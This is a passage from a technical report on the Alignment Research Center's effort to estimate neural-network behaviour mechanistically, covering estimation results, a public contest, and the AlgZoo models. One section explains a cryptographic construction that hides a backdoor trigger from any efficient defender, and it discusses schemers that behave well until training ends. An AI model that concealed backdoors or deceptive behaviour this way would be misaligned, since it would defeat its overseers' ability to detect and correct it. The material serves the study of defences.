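Disproving Neyman's conjecture might only show that he chose the wrong formal statement of ARC's principle, although he thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. It could be true, for example, because a clever verifier can meet both conditions by sampling, without checking anything that deserves to be called an explanation. The informal principle is even harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that a short explanation exists but nobody has found it. A long proof of the Hadamard conjecture that handled many separate cases and gave no simple reason would make that reply less convincing, but would not rule it out.

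ARC has not worked directly on Neyman's conjecture for some time. Its newer conjecture compares a mechanistic estimate with random sampling on the same network, so researchers can measure whether a particular explanation is good enough.

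## Can a prediction from the weights match random sampling?

A researcher can estimate a network's average output by sampling, without understanding anything about the network, by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs. If the output is 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.000025 and a typical error of 0.005. That is usually enough to tell an average of 0.49 from one of 0.5.

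In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made random sampling the standard its own methods have to meet. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a short explanation, can do at least as well as random sampling in the same running time. ARC says it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

### The conjecture and its conditions

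Let f(x) be the output of a network with parameters θ on a random string of bits x. The goal is to estimate the average output, E[f(x)]. In ARC's safety plan, f would combine a model with a catastrophe detector, so the average would be the probability of a catastrophe.

ARC's first version of the principle says that every network architecture has an estimator G that works for all settings of θ. For each θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

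1. G runs in time O(1/ε²) × (the time for one run of the network), where O means "up to a constant factor".
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[f(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[f(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The tolerance ε determines how long G can run. If ε is 0.01, G can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its squared error can't exceed the expected squared error of random sampling with that many runs.

Random sampling roughly meets the conditions on time and error, even with a blank explanation, so the conjecture would be almost trivial without the requirement that G be mechanistic. Because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, the principle isn't fully formal either.

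ARC limits the explanation's length partly because it hopes to build explanations alongside networks, using a similar amount of compute. Its other reason is philosophical. ARC would regard it as an outrageous coincidence if an object had much more independent structure than its size allows.

G must be fixed before θ is known, so it can't have facts about one particular network built into it. The explanation must also be the same for every ε, so it has to be useful whether G's time limit allows ten runs or ten million.

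### An explanation that contains the answer

This version is flawed because π could simply be the number E[f(x)]. G could then output π and be exactly right, even though π wouldn't explain why the average has that value.

ARC fixes this by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. G receives a random c and has to estimate the average of f(c, x) over x. The explanation can't depend on c. The condition on the error becomes

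E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[f(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[f(c, x)]],

where the subscripts show which input each average or variance runs over.

For example, c might be the beginning of a request to a chatbot and x the rest. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 averages, far too many for an explanation of a trillion-parameter network to list, so the explanation has to contain something about the network that helps with most of them. A 20-bit context would leave the loophole open, because a list of about a million answers would easily fit in the explanation. But the principle covers every architecture, including those with long contexts.

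G only has to be accurate on average over c. ARC could not require accuracy on every c, because a network might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. G would then have to predict the behaviour of even the most difficult program, using an explanation that contains no information about it.

The principle doesn't require G to check whether π is true. This is an important difference from Neyman's conjecture about reversible circuits, in which the verifier must reject almost all random circuits whatever advice it receives. Suppose someone tries billions of settings of θ and keeps the one whose average output is, by luck, furthest from one half. π may include the fact that θ was chosen this way, and G has to accept this without checking it. ARC also considered a version with checkable explanations, but it would let G run longer by a factor equal to the length of θ, which is about a trillion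 times as long for a network with a trillion parameters.

Another version treats θ as a computer program that must stop within a million steps. Solving this version would solve the principle for every architecture, because any network can be imitated by a program only slightly longer than its parameters. In a further version, the program is the context, so G gets no explanation of it. G's estimate must still approach the right answer for every program as its budget grows, so G would probably have to search for structure itself.

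### When only ten bits matter

ARC illustrates the principle with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, so a mechanistic estimator must also account for it to match sampling with the same amount of compute.

With 2^100 possible inputs, such a large difference can't be luck, so ARC infers that some structure is responsible. For instance, several gates might share an input, and the explanation could include this. Or the output might depend only on the first 10 bits, in which case the circuit would have just 1,024 distinct cases. If the output in each case were like a coin flip, we would expect 512 ones, give or take 16, so 502 ones, or 49 percent, would be ordinary.

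In that case, π should contain the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49 percent figure, because there is no reason for that value. G has to find it by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

If G has time for only 512 runs, it checks half of the cases and presumes that half of the others give 1. Suppose that the outputs really are like independent coin flips. The expected squared error is then 512 × 0.25 / 1,024², or about 0.00012. For sampling with 512 runs it is 0.25/512, or about 0.00049. The same calculation for other budgets gives these typical errors:

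| Runs allowed | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of the mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

Sampling does best relative to the mechanistic estimate when the budget is half the number of cases, and even then its squared error is four times as large. But four is only a constant factor. For a network with a trillion such cases and a budget of half a trillion runs, the mechanistic estimate would have the same modest advantage. This is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

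The gains can be much larger when there is more structure to use. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one in a million chance. All three occur together with probability 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find the catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total. ARC expects that an estimator that matched sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure, which is plausible but does not follow from the principle.

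### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

ARC first tested the principle on problems that have no trained parameters and so need no explanation. One problem was to estimate, given k random directions in n-dimensional space, what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of all k. Each of the k directions rules out half of the space, so this share is the size of an intersection of k random halfspaces. It is also the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs all zeros.

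Presuming independence gives 2^−k, but random directions are not exactly perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about ±0.1. If the cosine is +0.1, the true share for those two directions is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π), or about 0.26594, compared with 0.25 if we presume independence.

ARC's algorithm adds one direction at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates a function equal to 1 inside the region defined by the directions added so far and 0 outside it. For each new direction, it multiplies the polynomial by the new cut-off and replaces the result with the polynomial of limited degree that best approximates it. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

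Even a polynomial of degree 1 gives almost exactly the right answer for the two directions above. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, the best straight-line approximation to the first cut-off is 1/2 + z/√(2π), where z is the input's component along the first direction. Combining this with the second cut-off gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π), or 0.26592.

The degree d can rise as long as n^d is no larger than the number of samples that random sampling could use. With 100 dimensions and a budget of 10,000 samples, d can be at most 2. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC avoids this by using Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits bell-curve inputs. This method's running time is of order k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling, so it is faster when n is large and the required accuracy isn't extreme. ARC reports that the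 method competes with sampling in practice as well as in theory, but *Competing with sampling* gives no measured errors for it.

The same approach works for random logical formulas called k-CNFs, which are clauses joined by AND, where each clause joins k variables or their negations by OR. The task is to estimate how often random true-or-false values satisfy the whole formula. A clause with three different variables is true 7/8 of the time, so presuming independence gives 49/64, or about 0.766, for two clauses. If the two clauses share exactly one variable, negated in both or in neither, the true figure is 25/32, or about 0.781. The algorithm has to account for many such overlaps.

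It also works for the permanent of a grid whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. The permanent can be written as the average of a product in which each row of the grid contributes one factor, so it has the same form as the other two problems. For a 2 × 2 grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent ad + bc is the average of

s × t × (as + bt) × (cs + dt)

over random signs s and t.

ARC later presented these as relatively general methods for expectations of random products. They cover more than one artificial problem, but they rely on a particular kind of symmetry in how the random factors arise. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for halfspaces whose directions come from an uneven bell curve, or for halfspaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

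### Random networks

The strongest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average outputs on inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm is more efficient than sampling on random MLPs that are wide enough for their depth. Each weight in these networks is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the network's width, the number of units per layer.

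The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, tracking cumulants up to some order K. A simple version doesn't work because its error stays about the same however wide the network is. The problem is cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 at width 256, so its higher powers soon become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

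Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, they also track a number that summarises part of the next order of cumulants. With these two changes, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. When they removed the changes in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as their theory predicted.

For a fixed number of layers and sufficiently large n, the best version provably reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the best version is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants, as long as the target squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. The main experiments used ReLUs, and other common functions gave similar results.

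The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. The true averages came from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sample inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of about 1 to 10.

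Sampling also has advantages in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps rising, or when the depth keeps increasing.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When the researchers' code runs, most of the running time goes to small extra operations that barely affect the count. The researchers expect that better programming could fix this. They also left redundant calculations out of the count because a more specialised program could avoid them. The advantage over sampling is therefore clearer as a mathematical result than as a speedup from running the current code.

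### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was very confident that other people could improve the algorithm, especially for deep networks, so in 2026 it launched a public contest called the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. "White-box" means that contestants could use the weights, but they could also sample or combine methods. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

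Contestants wrote a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of every neuron. AIcrowd scored the final layer by

(average squared error) × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed),

and averaged this over many networks. A lower score was better. An entry could halve its score by using half of the allowed computation, but using even less brought no further reward. If a program exceeded its budget, AIcrowd replaced its estimates for that network with zeros.

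The networks in the warm-up round had 8 hidden layers. The leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order algorithm, combined with small trained networks that used its cumulant estimates to make better predictions. For Phase 1, the organisers raised the depth to 32 layers. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling instead, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

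A contestant known as jamesrahenry surveyed the published Phase 1 methods, with help from a language model, in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026). The gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the algorithm was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 16 layers on a machine with 61.5 gigabytes. An estimator limited to the first two cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. One contestant traced the problem to small errors in the estimated means. Later layers neither shrink nor magnify these errors on average, so the errors accumulate across all 32 layers.

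Several of the best published methods combined sampling with some analysis of the weights. One team sorted neurons into those almost always off, those almost always on, and the rest, then concentrated its samples on the rest. Its method had the lowest published squared error, about 2.2 × 10^−7. Two other teams independently replaced random inputs with the same carefully chosen set of 66,048 directions and reached an error of about 2.4 × 10^−7. Their method uses no random numbers when it runs, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense because it still relies on the chosen inputs being representative. Another contestant used a mechanistic estimate to correct the error in a sample, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.4.

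These are only the methods that people chose to publish. One contestant counted 1,405 graded submissions, 864 of which scored better than their own, and almost none of those 864 came with a description. jamesrahenry puts the leaders' squared errors at a few times 10^−9, about a hundredth of the best published result, and none of the leaders had explained their method. They may have had a much better algorithm, or their scores may have depended partly on the particular networks in the test. Another contestant pointed out in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance.

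AIcrowd planned to guard against this by running each team's final entry on new networks. It was still running these tests for Phase 1 when it opened Phase 2, so the public Phase 1 scores are provisional.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which they said was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (depth/width)^K. The ratio of depth to width is therefore a rough guide to how hard each setting is for the algorithm.

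| Setting | Hidden layers | Width | Depth/width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times less error than sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 256 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times less |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling once K is 4 |
| Warm-up round | 8 | 256 | 1/32 | Variants of ARC's algorithm appeared to lead |
| Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | 1/8 | Variations of sampling tended to lead |
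| Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | Winners due on 15 November 2026 |

By this measure, Phase 2 is about as hard as the 4-layer networks on which ARC's algorithm easily beat sampling. If K is 3, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower than in Phase 1. The comparison is rough because, according to Wu and colleagues, the effect of depth is difficult to analyse precisely. The organisers still expected 16 layers to be a challenge. But a win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would mostly confirm that such methods work when networks are wide for their depth, and would not reverse the result at 32 layers. A win for sampling would be more surprising, and worse for ARC's approach.

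Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, had $100,000 in prizes, on top of $50,000 for Phase 1. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, $30,000 across the two phases was for the methods that most improved ARC's understanding of the problem, with a preference for mechanistic ones. ARC can therefore reward a promising mechanistic idea that loses to sampling, so winning one of these prizes would not be evidence that a method matches sampling.

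### What networks that have learned nothing can show

A random network has learned nothing, so an explanation has nothing to explain. In the formal statement of the principle, the parameters θ and the explanation π are both empty for these problems, and the random weights are the context c. These problems test whether an estimator can predict a network's output from its weights when the weights contain no hidden pattern, but not whether every trained network has a short explanation or whether anyone can find one.

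Random weights also suit the presumption of independence unusually well, because the researchers chose each weight independently, whereas training changes the weights together to produce particular behaviour. Even in a network with a single very wide hidden layer, if someone chooses the second layer's weights adversarially, the largest cumulants may be high-order ones. An algorithm that drops high-order cumulants could then miss the most important terms. Alignment Research Center researchers did not expect cumulant propagation to work in that setting and are developing a different method.

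A small sign of this difficulty appeared when Wu and colleagues used their estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that this may be because their algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stopped being random as it learned.

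The inputs in all these experiments were also artificial. The estimator can start from the simple formula that describes bell-curve inputs. Real users' requests have no such formula, and Wu and colleagues list this among the main open problems.

The results still matter because sampling is the usual way to estimate a large network's average output, and it was not obvious that any method could beat it without running the network. Wu and colleagues showed that a mechanistic method can do so by a wide margin, at least for shallow, wide networks. If mechanistic methods had failed on those networks, it would have been hard to believe that they could work on trained networks, which are more complicated. The failure at 32 layers is a warning for the same reason, although cumulant propagation may just be the wrong mechanistic method for deep networks.

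ARC is betting that it can start with good methods for random networks and adapt them at each step of training. One argument for this is that trained networks probably keep much of the messiness of random ones, with structure added by training. Interpretability researchers who find a recognisable pattern in a trained network often have to set aside a lot of messy detail without knowing whether it matters. If they could reliably calculate the effect of that detail, they could concentrate on the structure that training added.

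The Alignment Research Center describes a more formal version of this idea. If some structure in a network would mislead an estimator, understanding that structure should allow a shorter description of the network. An estimator that works on random parameters might therefore work on any parameters that nobody can compress efficiently. The explanation of a trained network could then be a compressed version of the network, and the estimator would treat whatever remained as random. Nobody has shown that this works, and ARC's researchers aren't sure that a compressed version could be found during training.

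Random recurrent networks would be a harder test than random MLPs. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so patterns can build up over time even without training. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, so a random one could contain something close to a working program. ARC thinks matching sampling on them might be major progress towards the full principle.

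## Can explanations of trained networks be found at the cost of training?

Trained networks, unlike random ones, have learned structure to explain, and someone has to find the explanation. The matching sampling principle, in its main form, is only a claim that a short explanation exists. This would be little help if finding it took a thousand times as much computation as training the network. Christiano's riskier bet, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding it will not take that much computation.

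### Training and explaining at the same time

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a version of the principle that covers finding explanations, called "train and explain". In this version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into a network's parameters θ. The seed is a string of random bits that determines everything random in training, such as the starting weights and the choice of examples at each step. ARC conjectures that every T has a matching explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation π and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator G then receives the parameters T(s) and the explanation E(s). As in the main version, G must be mechanistic and do at least as well as sampling in the same running time, but its error is averaged over random seeds as well as contexts.

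Because E has the same seed as T, it can use every intermediate version of the network from the training run. Gradient descent builds structure through many small changes to the weights, and ARC hopes E can build the explanation in step with those changes.

If E takes exactly as long as T, finding the explanation doubles the cost of training. That is an alignment tax of 100 percent, which ARC calls a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant multiple, so it could still be true if E always took 50 times as long as T. The tax would then be 5,000 percent, which no company would pay voluntarily. These figures also leave out the cost of using the explanation, for instance to train the model against an estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that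 doesn't scale as well as training does. This rules out methods whose cost grows faster than the cost of training, but it still allows a large constant multiple.

The explainer E can depend on the training algorithm but not on the seed, so researchers would need one explainer for each way of training networks, not one for each network. The accuracy guarantee is an average over seeds, so E could fail badly on a few of them. If those were also the seeds that produced a schemer, a developer who trains one very large model would want a stronger guarantee.

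### What scrambling can hide

ARC wants to watch training because a finished network might hide its structure. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that most cryptographers believe is possible, shows how thoroughly structure could be hidden. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved what such obfuscation would mean for someone trying to detect a backdoor. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. A model that behaves well until it sees evidence that training is over would resemble a backdoored model, although nobody would have planted the behaviour.

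The proof concerns a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that source decides the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f*, which must disagree with f on the trigger but may disagree on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

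The defender can read all of the function's code and has to judge only one input. This is much easier than searching the code for an unknown trigger, which earlier cryptographic work had shown can be impossible in practice.

A defender with unlimited time can collect examples of the function's answers, fit a new function to them, and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects only a small fraction ε of inputs, it probably won't affect the examples, so the new function will usually give the original answer on the trigger. The disagreement then exposes the backdoor. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the defence reliable if ε is small enough, and a more flexible class of functions requires a smaller ε. The defence is also fast for any class that a fast algorithm can learn.

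For logical circuits in general, Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. The attacker starts with a circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers, and scrambles it. Once the trigger is known, the attacker changes the key so that it still gives every answer except the one for the trigger, writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the circuit, and scrambles it again.

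Suppose the attacker had written in the right answer instead. The circuit would then behave exactly like the original, so the scrambling would make the two indistinguishable. Switching to the wrong answer is also undetectable, because the right answer looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the changed key. So the defender can't tell that anything is wrong, even with the trigger and the complete code.

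Someone who had watched the attacker build the circuit would have seen them insert the wrong answer. ARC hopes that watching gradient descent would provide a similar advantage. In his overview for ARC, Winer says the organization believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes that withstand an adversary. The theorem supports this for a worst case in which the weights are scrambled, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would ever scramble a network this way, or that monitoring would be enough. A record of training contains every change to the weights, but someone still has to work out what mechanism the changes produced.

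The same paper has a more encouraging result about decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each result leads to another check or to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. The defender only has to count the checks made before reaching a leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose that the inputs are 100 random bits, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the two trees disagree on at most one input in 2^60. If the original tree checks p bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks q, then any input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. At least one in 2^(p + q) inputs matches, so p + q must be at least 60, and one of the trees must check at least 30 bits. A random input has less than about a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in the original tree, because the tree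 has at most 1,000 leaves and at most one input in 2^30 reaches each leaf at depth 30 or more. A long path is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once and is much faster than learning the tree from examples. It works by looking at how the tree reached its answer, which is roughly what ARC wants to do with networks. Real networks are much more complicated than decision trees, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast defence even for circuits with very few layers.

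### Training only the last layer

ARC's first serious attempt to explain trained networks, described in *Competing with sampling*, uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it. The trained weights combine the hidden units into a single total, and the network applies a simple function to this total to produce its output. If ARC could calculate the total's cumulants, it could estimate the network's average output.

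To do this, ARC approximates the total by a polynomial in the network's inputs. With a single input x from a standard bell curve, for example, the polynomial might be

a + bx + c(x² − 1).

Its mean is a, its variance is b² + 2c², and its third cumulant is 6b²c + 8c³. The later cumulants also depend only on a, b and c. With many inputs, the coefficients fill a series of large tables, and each cumulant is an infinite sum of terms calculated from them.

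ARC proposes using these tables as the explanation. They fit within the length limit as long as the number of samples the estimator has to match is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC's researchers believe E can learn the tables while gradient descent trains the second layer. This is plausible because the total is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so each coefficient is also a weighted sum, with the same weights.

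The estimator still has to add up the infinite sum, which it has time to do by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on layers that are large but not enormous, though it did not have a complete method. It also thought the finished algorithm might be complicated enough to run slower than sampling in practice.

This is the closest ARC's published work comes to the train-and-explain principle, and it shows what an explanation learned during training could look like. But training can't change the first layer, so the network can only combine random features in new ways. In an ordinary network, gradient descent also creates the features, and most of the structure ARC wants to explain would come from that process. ARC calls the setting fairly narrow and lists training both layers as a further problem.

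### The AlgZoo models

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) provides a collection of very small, fully trained networks to study. They have learned simple algorithms and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The collection has four families, one per task. Some of the networks are recurrent, which means they read a sequence one item at a time, and others are transformers.

ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and has studied three of them closely. An explanation of such a network has to produce a mechanistic estimate of how often the network is right on random sequences.

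| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the 10-parameter network by hand, which shows how the trained one works. After reading both numbers, one of its two hidden neurons holds how much the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The other holds how much the first exceeds the second. The output layer compares the two neurons and picks the position of the smaller number.

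The trained network does almost the same thing, but in some cases it gives the two numbers weights that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can make a mistake when the numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

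The explanation also did well on surprise accounting. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits of surprise. Checking which of the two numbers had more influence in four kinds of case added another 4, and checking that their influence was nearly equal in the other two kinds added 22, for a total of 40. ARC calls an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. (Finding a network that only one in 2^40 random settings would match takes 40 bits of optimisation.) ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits here, so little is left to explain.

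This analysis goes through nearly every case separately, which would not work for long sequences because the number of cases grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between cases. The 432-parameter network has too many cases even for this method, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

It found five neurons. One roughly holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. If the network reads 3 and then 9, these two neurons hold about 3 and 6. After it reads a 7, they hold about 9 and 0. The other three track how various maximums compare with the latest number, and two of these maximums leave out one earlier number. This is useful because when the number left out is the largest in the sequence, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used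 this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that gets 99 percent of sequences right.

But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are much harder to interpret. ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the explanation does not account for their errors. So ARC knows a good deal about how the network works, but cannot use this to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy.

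The standard is not especially strict, since a hundred random sequences would give an accuracy estimate with a typical error of about 2 percentage points, and the mechanistic method only has to match that with the same amount of computation. The method might get one network right by luck, so ARC suggests testing it on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC says it would regard success on most of its larger models, including this one, as a major research breakthrough.

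### Have outsiders solved it?

Several readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reader reports that a simple formula predicts four neurons well. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader calls this "far from a complete explanation" by ARC's standards.

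In the same discussion, another reader described the network's internal state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes a position in the sequence. Someone asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader made some progress by working out which neurons are active at each step and treating the rest of the calculation as linear, but did not report a finished estimate.

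A commenter on Christiano's post makes the much stronger claim of having calculated the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The claim is unverified, because the evidence is an AI-written summary and the code is in a private repository. The summary also gives the calculated and sampled accuracies as the same number, 0.953019. Even with a million random sequences, sampling has a typical error of about 0.0002, so an independent calculation would be very unlikely to match the sampled figure to six decimal places. The method may be sorting the mistakes in a sample into categories instead of predicting them from the weights.

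Christiano had told the same commenter that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with ARC's complete explanation of the 10-parameter network, but he was probably talking about scalable methods, which he went on to describe as ARC's focus. People worked out the explanations of small networks by hand. ARC regards that work mainly as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that produces mechanistic estimates without a person interpreting each neuron.

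The AlgZoo results therefore don't directly test whether E can keep up with T, but they are still discouraging. Even skilled people with plenty of time have not explained a network of 432 parameters, and nobody knows what an automatic method should look for. Large language models can easily do the tasks that the AlgZoo networks learned, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. Its researchers don't think other interpretability methods can explain the AlgZoo networks either.

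### How much do strict proofs cost?

Another way to test an explanation is to turn it into a proof about the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers. ARC funded the project, which is the transformer experiment behind its doubts about proofs. Each transformer had learned to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

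The transformer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies the number that gets the most attention. The researchers used different amounts of knowledge of this mechanism in 102 kinds of proof. The table lists four examples, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it checks every input | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
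| The three separate paths through the network | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full mechanism | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full mechanism, without one technique for combining errors | 2^21, or 2 million | 34.9% |

Some understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowered the proven accuracy by 25 points.

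The shorter proofs guarantee so much less because worst-case assumptions add up quickly. One important part of the network is the product of several grids of weights. Replacing each grid with a simpler one introduces a small error, and a short proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors. The resulting limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the proof useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. They suggest replacing proofs with heuristic guarantees for the typical case, which is what ARC wants to do.

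These proofs also provide some support for the train-and-explain idea. The researchers worked out the mechanism by studying one transformer, then applied the same proof strategies to all 151, which differed only in their random seeds. The proof that used the three paths worked almost equally well on all of them. So an explainer that works for every seed is possible in at least this simple case, although people had to design it. Such proofs are more useful for judging explanations than for finding them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them as a general test for explanations obtained by other methods, because a better explanation should give a tighter bound with a shorter proof.

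### Short programs as advice

An automatic explainer needs a format for its output. The polynomial tables suit only one kind of network, and a description such as "this neuron holds the maximum" is hard to generalise. Winer says ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some form of compression.

He gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself, without examples of human games. In principle, a random seed and a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm determine every weight in the finished network. The seed and program are therefore a complete description of AlphaZero, and far shorter than a list of its weights.

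Running this program means repeating all of training, which takes much longer than an estimator has. A list of the weights takes almost no time to read but doesn't show their structure. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs between these extremes, each longer than the one before but faster to run. The more time an estimator had, the shorter the program it could use, and the more of the structure that program would capture.

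He connects this with sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it, even though "it's random" covers everything important about it. Sophistication measures only the string's structure. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string, such that the bits needed to pick the string out of the set look random.

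For example, a string of 1,000 bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others are random has a Kolmogorov complexity of a little over 500 bits. Its sophistication is very low, because a short program can specify the set of all strings with a 0 in every second place, and the string is a typical member of that set.

ARC would like to treat networks the same way. A trained network is a very unusual setting of the weights, but it might be a typical member of some smaller collection that a program can specify. If so, an estimator designed for typical members of a collection, like those that work on random networks, might also work on the trained one. The advice would specify which collection to use. For a network that learned from real-world data, the program would also have to include what the network learned about the world, which is a separate problem.

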